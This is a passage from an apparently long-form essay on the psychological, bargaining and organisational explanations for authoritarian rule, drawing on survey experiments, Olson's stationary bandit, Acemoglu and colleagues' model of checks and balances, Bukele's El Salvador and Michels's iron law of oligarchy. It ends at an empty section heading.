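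Distrust of fellow citizens may have a similar effect, since someone who expects neighbours to cheat has a reason to want a leader who will stop them, even without a foreign enemy. Rice Business' *Why Some Voters Are More Open to Dominating Leaders* describes research by Marlon Mooijman, Krishnan Nair and Maryam Kouchaki on the belief that most people can be trusted. In American surveys, white Democrats trusted others the most and were the least fond of leaders who bend the rules. Black, Hispanic and Asian Democrats were often closer to right-wing white voters on this question. In one experiment, participants shared a pool of $10 with a group, and those who saw the other members take no money were less likely to want a forceful leader.

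Dominance and prestige are hard to separate in practice. Ethiopian hunter-gatherers saw many male leaders as both dominant and prestigious, and other research suggests that dominant people gain little standing unless they also benefit the group. Elections make the distinction harder still, because voters who choose a bully give him power freely, which is how prestigious leaders gain it. They may admire him for threatening foreigners or the other party, and not expect to be threatened themselves.

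### Economic hardship

Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader*, argued that economic trouble makes dominant leaders more attractive. Their reasoning resembles compensatory control theory, with economic hardship causing the loss of control.

The researchers first surveyed 750 Americans on the day of the third presidential debate in 2016. A separate group had rated Donald Trump as more dominant and less prestigious than Hillary Clinton. People living in postcodes with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to prefer Trump to Clinton, after the researchers allowed for political orientation. But they were also more likely to reject both candidates, and the two coefficients were almost the same size (4.51 and 4.27), so hardship may have turned people against Clinton as much as it drew them to a dominant leader.

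The second survey avoided the peculiarities of those two candidates by asking 1,403 Americans what kind of leader they wanted for their own town. Those in struggling areas wanted a leader with more dominance and less prestige. Both results narrowly met the usual standard of statistical significance.

In the third and by far the largest study, Kakkar and Sivanathan combined unemployment figures with World Values Survey answers collected since 1994 from 138,323 people in 69 countries. Respondents said whether it would be good to have "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Approval was higher where unemployment had risen, but the coefficient was only 0.01 on a four-point scale. The part of the effect attributed to a feeling of lost control was 0.0002. With so many respondents, even a tiny association can be statistically significant.

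The American surveys asked about forceful personalities, whereas the World Values Survey asked about a leader unconstrained by parliament and elections. Kakkar and Sivanathan regard the latter question as a demanding test, because some people who want a dominant leader would still want him to obey the constitution. But people who dislike their parliament could equally support such a leader without particularly wanting a dominant one.

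Other answers in the World Values Survey support that second reading. Between 2010 and 2016, respondents who feared losing their jobs, or whose families had gone without food or medicine, were more favourable both to a strong leader and to letting experts make decisions instead of the government. Once these economic worries were taken into account, a feeling of lost control did not reliably predict either preference. Experts are an imperfect stand-in for prestigious leaders, since unelected technocrats can serve a dictator. But the pattern suggests that hardship makes people want alternatives to ordinary politics, of which a dominant leader is only one.

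### Choosing faces for war and peace

Laustsen and colleagues tested the effect of conflict more directly. They randomly assigned participants in 25 countries to one of three groups and asked them to choose a national leader. One group imagined that their country was at war and threatened by enemies, another imagined peace and friendly relations, and a control group was given no scenario.

Each participant then saw ten pairs of faces that resembled people in their own country. The researchers made each pair from a single photograph, using a computer to make the face look more dominant in one version and less dominant in the other. Because the two versions were otherwise so similar, differences in age, sex or ethnicity could not explain which face a participant chose.

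Participants picked the dominant face 54% of the time in the war group, 46% in the control group and 42% in the peace group. Without a conflict in mind, people slightly preferred the less dominant face. The difference between war and peace was statistically significant in 19 of the 25 countries. In Chile, Denmark, Germany and Singapore it was in the same direction but not statistically significant. There was no sign of it in Nigeria or Russia, and the researchers could not explain why.

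The most authoritarian participants, as measured by RWA, were 14 percentage points more likely to choose a dominant face than the least authoritarian, and the gap between the highest and lowest scorers on SDO was 9 points. The war scenario had a slightly larger effect on people with low RWA scores, which fits the evidence that threat most affects those who are not already authoritarian.

The consistency across countries is impressive, but most of the samples consisted of students or other easily recruited volunteers, and the researchers did not register their analyses in advance. Comparing countries, they also found that some measures of past conflict and military spending were associated with a stronger preference for dominance. They rightly call this comparison exploratory, since it covers only 25 countries and the samples are so uneven.

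The face a person chooses is also only indirect evidence of the style of government they want. The traits participants said they wanted had a correlation of only 0.20 with the faces they had picked. Imagining war raised the stated preference for dominance by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Ukraine in March 2022

Imagining a war at a computer may feel nothing like living through one, so Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians about two weeks after the Russian invasion of 2022 for *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?* (2025). The respondents were aged 18 to 55 and lived in cities of at least 50,000 people. The researchers surveyed 811 of them again in April.

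This time the researchers asked half the respondents what leader they would want if they had to elect one immediately, during the war, and asked the other half to imagine that peace had returned and say what leader they would want then. Among those choosing a leader for the war, competence scored 0.89 out of 1, warmth 0.70 and dominance only 0.53. Thinking about peace lowered the score for dominance by 0.033.

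The shifts were about as small as those in the 25-country study:

| Effect of war, compared with peace (scale from 0 to 1) | Imagined war, 25 countries | Real war, Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for dominance | +0.04 | +0.033 |
| Wish for warmth | −0.03 | −0.039 |
| Wish for competence | no reliable change | −0.022 |

The second survey gives the Ukrainian result some support. This time everyone answered with the war in mind, and people who had imagined peace in March raised their score for dominance by 0.048. Those who had answered about the war both times hardly changed their scores, so the rise probably came from the change of question rather than another month of fighting.

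The low score for dominance depends partly on how the researchers grouped the traits. In Ukraine they counted "strong" as part of competence, because respondents who wanted a strong leader also tended to want a competent and trustworthy one. In the 25-country study they counted it as part of dominance. Ukrainians may have wanted a strong leader without wanting one who would dominate them.

The survey also bears on the fear account. Respondents who became angrier and more hostile between March and April wanted more dominant leaders, while those who became more afraid did not. People may turn to dominant leaders to hit back rather than for protection. The researchers controlled for other emotions, such as sadness, but something else that changed during that month could have affected both anger and preferences. Ukrainians were also defending themselves against an invader, so the result may not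 hold for a country that starts a war.

### What a small shift can explain

The effect of 0.033 is about a fifth of a point on the original seven-point scale. The gap between dominance and warmth was five times as large as this effect, and the gap between dominance and competence was eleven times as large. The effect is too small to make people who want competent leaders want a tyrant instead.

The face experiment implies that if two candidates differed only in how dominant they looked, war would raise the more dominant-looking one's share of the vote from 46% to 54%. Real candidates also differ in party, record and policy, and most voters have already made up their minds. If only one voter in ten were open to such impressions, an 8-point change among them would move the total by less than one point, which could still decide a close election.

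Even a narrow victory can have lasting consequences if the winner then removes the checks on his power. In that case, the voters' preference for dominance explains how he got into office, but not why the courts, the legislature and his own party failed to stop him from becoming a dictator.

Laustsen and colleagues suggest that dominant politicians could stir up hostility to make themselves more attractive, citing Vladimir Putin's rhetoric about Ukraine and the West. This would connect the wish to dominate with the willingness to follow, since an ambitious leader could create the conditions that favour him. The effects are small, so he probably could not gain much support this way unless hostility also helped him by some other route, such as giving him an excuse to jail his opponents.

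### Resisting domination

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought that disliking domination was as important in human politics as wanting to dominate. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) he asked why chimpanzees and gorillas live under dominant males while many human foragers had no one who could give orders. He argued that foragers had ambitions too, but that the weaker members of a band acted together to keep any ambitious individual down. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group as a whole dominates anyone who tries to dominate it.

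Foragers usually began with mild measures. They gossiped about a man who acted superior, made fun of him or ignored his orders. If he persisted, they could move away or expel him, and in extreme cases they killed him. The !Kung of the Kalahari belittled the meat that a successful hunter brought home. They told the anthropologist Richard Lee that they did this to stop a young man from thinking of himself as a chief.

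Boehm's evidence came from other anthropologists' accounts. For a 1993 article, he searched the literature on 48 small societies and found such sanctions on several continents. But the accounts vary in quality, and most of the anthropologists had not set out to study how people restrain bullies. They were more likely to record a dramatic killing than to notice people quietly giving in to a strong man.

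Some critics give more weight to how foragers lived. The anthropologist James Woodburn pointed out that peoples such as the Hadza of Tanzania ate their food soon after getting it, stored little, and could easily leave a camp they disliked. Every man also had weapons that could kill. A bully could therefore seize little, and his victims could leave or kill him. Boehm's defenders can reply that these conditions explain why resistance succeeded, but that people must also have wanted to resist.

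Others doubt that recent foragers are a good guide to the distant past. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that early human societies were probably much more varied than small egalitarian bands. The foragers of the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves without farming. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), accepted Boehm's view that people deliberately resisted domination, but rejected his assumption that nearly everyone lived as equals until agriculture. The equality Boehm described was mainly among adult men, who in many of these societies had authority over women.

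These criticisms weaken Boehm's historical claims more than his psychological ones. Resentment of domination can be widespread even in unequal societies, if conditions there make it hard to act on. Ridicule and desertion can restrain a bully in a camp of thirty people, but they are much less effective against a ruler with a paid army.

### Submission as a hidden motive

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that foragers had a strong norm against domination and that modern people have inherited it. But he argues that because dominance and submission are deeply rooted in primate psychology, people still have both motives and hide them, often by describing dominance as prestige. Employees who would hate to submit to a boss can tell themselves that they are following an admirable leader. The same relabeling might help explain why people condemn foreign tyrants but make excuses for their own rulers.

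In 2020 Hanson polled his Twitter followers about 16 kinds of decision. For each, they could leave the choice to individuals and organisations, vote on it together, or give it to authorities who kept their jobs for life and picked their successors. When he asked about decisions in general, voting was three times as popular as authorities. On the specific questions the averages were much closer, at 26% for voting and 22% for authorities. Hanson concluded that people only pretend to disapprove of dominance.

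The poll is too weak to support that conclusion. The respondents chose to follow Hanson and to answer, and he notes that his followers tend to be technical people, who may have imagined that they would be the rulers. They were most willing to accept rulers on technical subjects, which looks more like deference to expertise than a wish to submit. And if voting and rulers together received 48%, about half of the answers favoured letting people decide for themselves, which we would not expect from people who secretly want to be ruled.

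Hanson's broader argument is hard to test for another reason. If people who obey are submitting, and people who object are hiding their wish to submit, no behaviour could count against the theory. To be testable, it would need to predict something that prestige alone does not, such as people obeying a leader more readily after learning that he can punish them, even when he cannot find out whether they obeyed.

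### Why the same motives produce different governments

The dominance account faces a similar danger. Its supporters can say that people obey a dictator because dominance attracts them, and that they overthrow him because they resent it. Like supporters of compensatory control theory, they need to say in advance whether they expect obedience or revolt.

Constant motives cannot explain why some countries are more authoritarian than others, just as they cannot explain when authoritarian rule returns. National differences in the preference for dominant leaders do not seem to explain it either. Averaged over all three situations in the 25-country study, participants chose the dominant face 44% of the time in both Denmark and China, 47% in Russia and 52% in the United States. The samples do not represent whole populations, so the exact ranking means little. But if a preference for dominant leaders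 were the main cause of authoritarian rule, we would expect a larger difference between Denmark and China.

Smith's view of slavery suggests a better use for the account. If the wish to dominate is roughly constant, the amount of domination will depend on how difficult and risky it is to dominate others. A free press, independent courts and an army that refuses illegal orders all make seizing power harder. An external enemy may make it slightly easier because people are more willing to accept a forceful leader, and distrust among citizens may make it easier still because they are less likely to unite against him.

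Voters can also want a forceful leader and still insist on the right to remove him. Winston Churchill led Britain through the war against Germany, and British voters voted him out in July 1945, while Japan was still fighting.

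## Authoritarian rule as a bargain

In the bargain account, people may dislike obeying an unchecked ruler and still think it worthwhile, just as they dislike paying for insurance but buy it anyway. This explanation doesn't depend on a wish to submit or a love of domineering. If it is right, support for the ruler should grow when the likely alternatives get worse, whatever his subjects' personalities.

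### One ruler or many predators

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for this bargain in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote in exile in Paris during the English civil wars. He argued that without a common power to keep the peace, even peaceful people have to strike first, because they cannot trust their neighbours not to, and nobody farms or builds, because anyone can take the results. He concluded that people are better off agreeing with one another to obey a single sovereign.

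Hobbes's sovereign promises his subjects nothing in return for their obedience. The subjects make the agreement among themselves, so he cannot break it, and they have no right to depose him for ruling badly. Hobbes admitted that the sovereign might mistreat them, but thought the worst government caused far less misery than civil war. He also thought a king had a selfish reason to look after his subjects, since he could not be rich or safe if they were poor and weak. Hobbes's subjects submit out of fear, because they judge a sovereign less dangerous than civil war, whereas Fromm's submit to get relief from freedom.

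John Locke replied in 1689 that nobody would be so foolish as to guard against polecats and foxes by letting lions eat him. A sovereign with an army can do more harm than any neighbour. The value of the bargain also depends on what would happen without him. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) points out that people everywhere have local groups and leaders who keep some order, rather than living each against all the others. A national ruler often imposes himself on communities that already have both. Hobbes made the bargain look better than it usually is by comparing the sovereign with the worst possible alternative. But where armed gangs have overwhelmed the local groups, the alternative can come close to what he feared.

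### What a settled bandit leaves behind

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why even an entirely selfish ruler might be worth having. His example was China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also fought bandits, and most of those he taxed apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson reasoned that a roving bandit takes everything he can, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. A "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, will be robbing the same people next year. He therefore gains by leaving them enough to go on working, stopping them from killing one another, and providing anything else that raises their output enough for the extra taxes to cover its cost.

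Suppose, for illustration, that a region's output is Y = 100(1−t), where t is the share the ruler takes in tax. Output falls as the tax rises because people have less reason to work. A roving bandit takes everything, so t = 1, and once people expect this they produce nothing. A settled autocrat maximizes his revenue, tY = 100t(1−t), by setting t = 1/2. Output is then 50, of which he collects 25 and his subjects keep 25. He leaves them half out of self-interest, because a 60% tax would bring him only 24.

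McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, compared the autocrat with a ruling majority whose members also earn market income. Suppose the majority earns 40% of the region's market income. It gains from taxing everyone else but bears part of the damage taxes do to production. Its total income, tY + 0.4(1−t)Y, is largest when t = 1/6.

| | Tax rate | Output | Tax taken | After-tax income |
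|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roving bandit | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settled autocrat | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Ruling group with 40% of market income | 16.7% | 83.3 | 13.9 | 69.4 |

The group's members earn 40% of that 69.4, so everyone else keeps 41.7. The same people would have kept 15 under the autocrat. If the group earned half or more of all market income, it would do best in this example by taking nothing. McGuire and Olson call such a group a "super-encompassing" interest, and prove that it redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

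The ruler's restraint therefore depends on his profiting from what people produce. An autocrat who takes half of all income gets 50 cents of every extra dollar, so he will pay for a road only if it adds at least two dollars of output for each dollar it costs. He has no financial reason to spend anything on people whose work adds nothing to his revenue. If he could get his income without his subjects, from oil or perhaps from machines, he would have little reason to spare any of them. Olson compared the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though ranchers also send their cattle to slaughter.

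Olson concluded that no large society had ever obtained order by voluntary agreement. In a band of a few families, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace and so has a reason to help keep it. In a population of a million, each person bears the whole burden of his own effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson thought that the people best organised for violence had imposed order and later claimed that their subjects had wanted them to. His theory can explain why people are glad that a warlord stays, but not why anyone would exchange a democracy for one, since by his own reasoning a majority government takes less.

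### Why voters remove checks and balances

Yet voters sometimes give up the checks that protect them. In 1999, 72% of those who voted in Venezuela approved a constitution that abolished one chamber of the legislature and moved some of its powers to President Hugo Chávez. New constitutions that strengthened the president won 64% of the vote in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. Some voters may accept weaker checks to keep the other party out of power, and *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) shows that a poor majority could also gain from them directly.

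In their model, a poor majority elects a president who wants money for himself but also cares somewhat about the poor. If there are no checks on him, he taxes as much as he can, keeps some of the revenue and gives the rest to the poor. This is exactly what he wants, so a bribe large enough to change his mind would cost the rich more than they would gain. If there are checks, the legislature stops him from keeping any revenue, and the poor get all of it unless the rich organise and bribe him. Checks also make him cheaper to bribe, because he gains nothing from office and the first dollars of a bribe mean more to him than they would to someone who was already rich.

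Which danger is greater depends on the chance, q, that the rich can organise a bribe. Let T be the most that the government can raise in tax, and R* the amount that an unchecked president would keep. If politicians care mainly about money, a bribed president gives the poor nothing. With checks, the poor lose T with probability q, and without checks they lose R* for certain. They do better without checks if

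q > R*/T.

For example, if an unchecked president would keep 20% of revenue, poor voters should remove the checks once they think the chance of a bribe is above 20%.

The threshold changes if politicians care more about the people they represent. The rich then have to compensate the president for letting his supporters down, and they no longer gain by taking everything. The poor lose less when he accepts a bribe, so they will tolerate a higher risk of bribery. The condition becomes q > v′(R*)R*/v(R*), where v is the value the president places on money and v′ is the value of one more dollar. If he values money in proportion to its square root, the threshold is 50%.

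In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, voters always keep the checks if the rich can never bribe anyone. Courts that catch bribery also encourage voters to keep the checks, because they reduce the risk that checks bring. In some versions of the model, voters are more likely to remove checks where there is more to tax, such as oil, and where incomes are more unequal. A greater ability to bribe benefits the rich only until q passes the threshold, when voters remove the checks and the rich lose all their influence.

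The evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't establish it. Supporters of the new constitutions in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia argued that an oligarchy controlled the legislature, though Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the presidents did not explicitly claim in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to buy. They also analysed a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries. Poorer people and those who favoured redistribution were more willing to let the president close the congress in countries where the elite seemed to have more control over politics than in countries where democracy was stronger. But people who think the rich control the congress may simply be angry with it, and they would then give the same answers as people making the calculation in the model.

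### Popular despotism

Both theories so far treat the bargain as an exchange of money and protection. The economist William Coleman thought that a population could also support an unchecked ruler because it needed him to complete a shared task. In *Popular Despotism* (2012), he uses the title phrase for regimes in which most people willingly accept having no real competition for power. He wanted to explain these regimes without assuming that Russians or Chinese people have a special liking for authority.

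His model is a pirate ship. Everyone aboard wants to stay afloat, catch prey and escape the hangman, and nobody can achieve any of this alone or do well if the rest fail. The crew obey the captain because someone has to coordinate them, and they see no point in having an opposition party. But his authority lasts only as long as they need him. After the mutiny on the *Bounty*, the crew obeyed Fletcher Christian because their lives depended on his seamanship. Once they had landed on Pitcairn Island and burnt the ship, they no longer needed his skill.

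On Coleman's account, Napoleon offered the French mastery of Europe, where a haberdasher's clerk could become a king and everyone could share the glory. Vladimir Putin offered Russians a national recovery after defeat in the Cold War, and revenge on terrorists and oligarchs. Coleman doubted that prosperity could serve as a common cause for long, because people can gain wealth at one another's expense. Since truly common causes are rare and temporary, he expected popular despotisms to become less popular or less despotic over time. A ruler whose project was losing its appeal might turn to terror, or to propaganda about national unity.

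A weakness of this theory is that a project is easy to find after the event. Coleman identified Singapore's project as survival and, less confidently, China's as growth. Putin's later career also suggests that a ruler can start a new project when the old one runs out. His approval ratings had fallen by 2013 and rose sharply when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia has since become more despotic and open opposition to Putin much more dangerous, so his popularity is harder to judge. To test Coleman's theory properly, researchers would have to name the project in advance, say what would count as completing it, and then see whether support declined.

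### El Salvador under Bukele

El Salvador is close to such a test, because President Nayib Bukele's project of defeating the gangs is unusually clear. In 2015 the country had about 103 homicides per 100,000 people, one of the highest rates in the world. Gangs extorted money from shops and bus drivers and decided who could enter a neighbourhood. This was closer to Olson's banditry than to ordinary crime, although the gangs were settled enough to collect regular payments.

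El Salvador's official homicide rate had fallen to about 50 per 100,000 people by 2018, the year before Bukele took office, and to about 18 in 2021. In March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days. The legislature then declared a state of exception, which suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest and let the police hold people for 15 days without bringing them before a judge. Legislators have renewed it every month since. The security forces have arrested more than 80,000 people, over 1% of the population, and have released several thousand of them as innocent. Human rights groups have counted hundreds of deaths in custody. The official homicide rate for 2024 was 1.9.

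Critics dispute both the official homicide count and the reason for the fall. The count leaves out people killed by the police or army in reported clashes, and critics say it also omits some bodies found in hidden graves. Even if the true 2024 rate were twice the official one, it would still be less than a tenth of the 2018 rate. The cause is harder to settle. Most of the decline since 2015 came before the state of exception, so the mass arrests cannot explain all of it. The Salvadoran news site El Faro reported that Bukele's government had secretly negotiated with the gangs to reduce killings, and in 2021 the United States Treasury sanctioned two officials over such talks. Bukele denies making any deal. The arrests probably did more to end extortion and gang control of the streets, which people notice every day and homicide figures do not measure.

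Bukele had removed important checks before the state of exception began. In May 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, used its new legislative majority to dismiss the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional chamber. The replacement judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which most lawyers had thought the constitution forbade. He won that term in February 2024 with about 85% of the valid vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature. In July 2025 legislators voted 57 to 3 to abolish presidential term limits, lengthen the term from five years to six and end run-off elections (The Rio Times, *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll*, 2026). Bukele is now running for a third term in the election of 28 February 2027.

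The polls look broadly consistent with the bargain account. Canal 12's *Costo de la vida continúa preocupando a los salvadoreños* reports a CID Gallup survey of September 2026 in which 92% approved of Bukele, 98% rated his work on security favourably and 87% wanted the state of exception to continue. Diario El Mundo's *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población* (2026) gives the same pollster's approval figure as 94%. A November telephone poll of 1,200 people by LPG Datos, the research unit of a Salvadoran newspaper, put approval at 88.1%, according to ABC Color's *El 60 % de salvadoreños cree que Bukele es el mejor candidato* (2026). That was 3.8 points lower than in January but 2.6 points higher than in May.

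These figures may exaggerate his support, because people who can go to prison on the word of an anonymous informer have a reason to give pollsters safe answers. In the November poll, 55.1% chose Nuevas Ideas but 41.2% named no party, and 15.4% declined to say who would make the best president. Still, no rival candidate got more than 2.2% on that question, and the fall in violence gives people an obvious reason to approve of him.

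Coleman's theory implies that Bukele's support should decline as Salvadorans come to take their safety for granted, and their concerns have already begun to shift. In the November poll, they considered the economy the country's main problem. About 71% named Bukele as the candidate best able to handle security, but only 51% named him for the economy. El Comercio's *Mantiene una alta popularidad* describes a growing expectation that prosperity should follow security. But his approval has hardly changed after more than four years of the state of exception. People may believe that the gangs would return if he left. In that case the project never ends, and renewing the emergency every month helps sustain that belief.

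Acemoglu and colleagues' model fits El Salvador less well. Many voters did think the two parties that had governed before Bukele were corrupt, and one former president had pleaded guilty to embezzling public money. But Bukele offered voters safety rather than redistribution, and the country never held a referendum on removing term limits.

### Who enforces the bargain

People who give up checks on a ruler in exchange for security cannot sue if he stops providing it, because he controls the courts. Economists call this a commitment problem. The ruler would gain if others could rely on his promise, but he has no way to bind himself to it. Olson thought this followed from the definition of an autocrat, since a ruler whom a judge could hold to his word would not be one. Sensible people should therefore expect the terms to get worse once they agree, and either demand a great deal in advance or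 refuse.

Acemoglu and colleagues' model largely avoids the problem of a ruler changing the terms of the bargain, because it covers a single presidential term and assumes that the president cares about the poor. They note that if politicians cared only about money, the poor would never want to remove the checks. In El Salvador the terms did change. The people who voted for Bukele in 2024 elected him for five years, and the legislature then let him stay in office for as long as he keeps winning elections. In May 2025 the police also went beyond what a bargain over gangs had obviously included when they arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who had investigated government corruption for the human rights group Cristosal.

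Defenders of the bargain account can reply that a ruler who plans to stay in power has a reason to protect his reputation. Suppose an orchard is worth $1,000 and yields $100 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to be in power for thirty years gains more by taxing it than by seizing it, and if he seizes one orchard, nobody will plant another. But a ruler who expects to fall next year will seize it, so his promise is least reliable when he is in danger. Olson thought that subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life, and that hereditary succession helped by giving the king an interest in what happened after his death. Even so, he could find no long unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property.

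Reputation also depends on people finding out when the ruler breaks his word. Gratton and Lee (2023) describe how governments in Poland, Hungary and Turkey made state agencies produce favourable or misleading information. A ruler who controls the crime statistics can claim to have kept his promise even when he hasn't, though he will find it harder to deceive people about whether a gang still runs their street. Polish voters removed their government in 2023 despite its control of the public broadcaster, but they still had competitive elections.

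A different reply is that the ruler's own supporters can hold him to his promises. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a ruler who needs captains to fight off challengers. In its example, the ruler collects 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and each side brings 30 captains. To make fighting worth the risk, the ruler has to promise each captain 2.5 a year, or 75 in total.

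If he cheats all his captains after winning, he can keep the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives, when nobody will defend him. Allowing for the lower value of future income, this is worth 360 to him, while keeping his word is worth only 100. The captains can foresee this, so they refuse to fight. He can solve this by letting them meet as a court, where each learns how he treats the others. The court can depose him at once if he cheats. Cheating is then worth nothing, so the captains can believe his promise. Giving supporters the power to remove a ruler therefore makes him stronger.

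In practice, courts and ruling parties do not always have the power to restrain a dictator. Meng's *Accessing the State* argues that institutions do so only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which makes them possible challengers. A party congress that only applauds the leader does not restrain him. But insiders are a real threat to dictators. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups deposed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers he counted between 1945 and 2002.

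Myerson says explicitly that the essential contract is between the leader and his active supporters, not the general population. In his example, the captains receive 83% of the revenue and have no reason to depose a ruler who pays them promptly by robbing everyone else. Ordinary people benefit only if the captains need them or share their interests. This is a serious problem for the bargain account, because the people whose acceptance it is meant to explain cannot enforce the terms.

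Rulers have sometimes solved the problem by giving up some of their power to a wider group. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the English Crown could borrow far more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament could now make it repay. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, this constraint made the Crown better able to pursue its goals, including winning wars against France. But it also meant that the king no longer ruled unchecked.

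Bukele still has to win elections, so Salvadorans can end the arrangement by voting him out if officials count the votes honestly and his rivals are free to campaign. No rival got more than 2.2% in the November poll, so the February 2027 election is unlikely to show whether he would leave office if he lost.

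## Authoritarian rule without popular demand

Myerson's captains can depose their ruler because there are few of them and they meet. The people whose taxes pay the captains are far more numerous and have no such meeting. According to the fourth account, this difference is enough to explain authoritarian rule, because a small group that can act together defeats a large population that cannot, whatever the population wants.

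Suppose a dictator has 20,000 armed men in a country of ten million adults, and nine million of those adults want him gone. If all nine million marched on the palace together, he would probably fall. But each of them must decide whether to march without knowing how many others will. Anyone who marches with only a few others risks prison, and, as in Olson's population of a million, one person's effort makes almost no difference. Each person therefore has good reason to wait, so nine million people can go on obeying a ruler they want gone. The soldiers don't have this problem, because their officers tell them where to be and pay them for going.

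This account assumes very little about human nature. It requires some ambitious people, a way of organising them, and a public that cannot coordinate. People don't have to fear freedom, be drawn to dominant men or be satisfied with a bargain. The account also fits Boehm's foragers, since thirty people who eat together can easily find out that they all resent the same bully.

### A harvest worth seizing

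If organised minorities imposed the first states, those states should have appeared where rulers could easily seize what people produced. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that the rise of states depended more on the type of crop than on the amount of food. The older view is that farming raised output, and the surplus fed kings, soldiers and officials.

Farmers who grow wheat or rice harvest it in a short season and store it for the rest of the year. A tax collector who arrives after the harvest finds the food in one place and can carry it off to feed an army. Cassava farmers can leave the roots in the ground and dig them up as needed. Harvested roots soon rot and are heavy with water, so a distant ruler can do little with them.

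Mayshar and colleagues also doubt that a surplus had to come before taxation. A ruler can take grain from farmers who grow only enough to live on. The population then shrinks until each remaining farmer has enough land to feed a family and pay the tax, so taxation creates the surplus.

Their main test used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies, most of them observed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It grades political hierarchy from 1, for societies with no authority above the local community, to 5, for large states. Societies that relied mainly on cereals scored 0.70 higher on average. But rulers may have made their subjects grow grain because it was easy to tax, so the researchers needed a measure that rulers could not influence. They used climate data to estimate how many more calories cereals could yield than roots and tubers in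 each place. When they used this advantage to predict which societies would grow cereals, the estimated effect rose to more than one level, about the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom. The overall productivity of the land had no reliable effect.

The researchers then studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after Columbus, using estimates of political hierarchy at 50-year intervals for the territories of 159 modern countries. Hierarchy grew where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots, but not where they only made land more productive. This is useful evidence because fixed features of a region, such as its distance from the equator, cannot explain a change over time.

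A replication with the same title by Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main ethnographic results but found them less secure than they looked. When the replication capped the most extreme 3% of values for the advantage of cereals, the effect of growing cereals was no longer statistically significant. Among farming societies, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy, whether they grew mainly cereals or roots. In one version that also controlled for climate zones, land productivity mattered but cereals did not. The replication did not cover the crop exchange or the archaeological evidence, so it weakens only the ethnographic part of the case.

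Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages and inferred the order in which their institutions changed. Grain cultivation most likely came before states and predicted later taxation, while intensive farming was as likely to be a result of state formation as a cause. They caution that their model limits causal conclusions and that some samples were small.

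*The Origins of States* describes a rival explanation from David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who found that states emerged more quickly in rich environments that people could not easily leave. They reject explanations based on crop type or imposition by elites. On their view, a ruler's advantage could come from having subjects who had few other places to go.

Even if Mayshar and colleagues are right about grain, farmers may have wanted a ruler. Stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors, and in the researchers' formal model farmers are better off under a selfish elite than under bandits, as Olson argued. The evidence about crops helps explain where rulers could support themselves, but it doesn't show whether their subjects wanted them.

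### Why officials end up in control

Force cannot explain why a few people come to control organisations that others join freely. The sociologist Robert Michels studied this problem in *Political Parties* (1911). His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had once belonged. The party campaigned for democracy and equality and had more than 700,000 members. Michels reasoned that if any large organisation could govern itself democratically, this one should, but he concluded that its paid officials ran it.

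Michels argued that an organisation's members give up control for practical reasons. Hundreds of thousands of people cannot meet to settle every budget or negotiate every strike, so they appoint full-time staff. The staff learn law, finance and negotiation, and after a few years the members cannot easily replace them. Officials also edit the party newspapers, manage the funds and prepare the agenda for congresses. Most members rarely attend meetings and are grateful that somebody else does the work. Many officials are former manual workers who would have to return to the factory if they lost their posts, so they put the organisation's safety ahead of its founding goals. Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy" and called it the iron law of oligarchy.

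If he was right, people who want to overthrow a dictator cannot win without an organisation, but that organisation gives its own leaders the means to rule. This may be one reason fallen autocracies so often give way to new ones.

Michels's iron law does not always hold. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and incumbents regularly lost. Its local branches were strong, and its officials faced stronger rivals than the officials Michels studied did. They also had less to lose by leaving office, because they earned little more than working printers.

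Michels explains why control within an organisation tends to pass to a few people, but his argument stops well short of explaining dictatorship. Even if every party in a country were an oligarchy, voters could still replace one group of oligarchs with another. Something else has to explain why those in control can sometimes stop holding real elections.

### The price of loyalty

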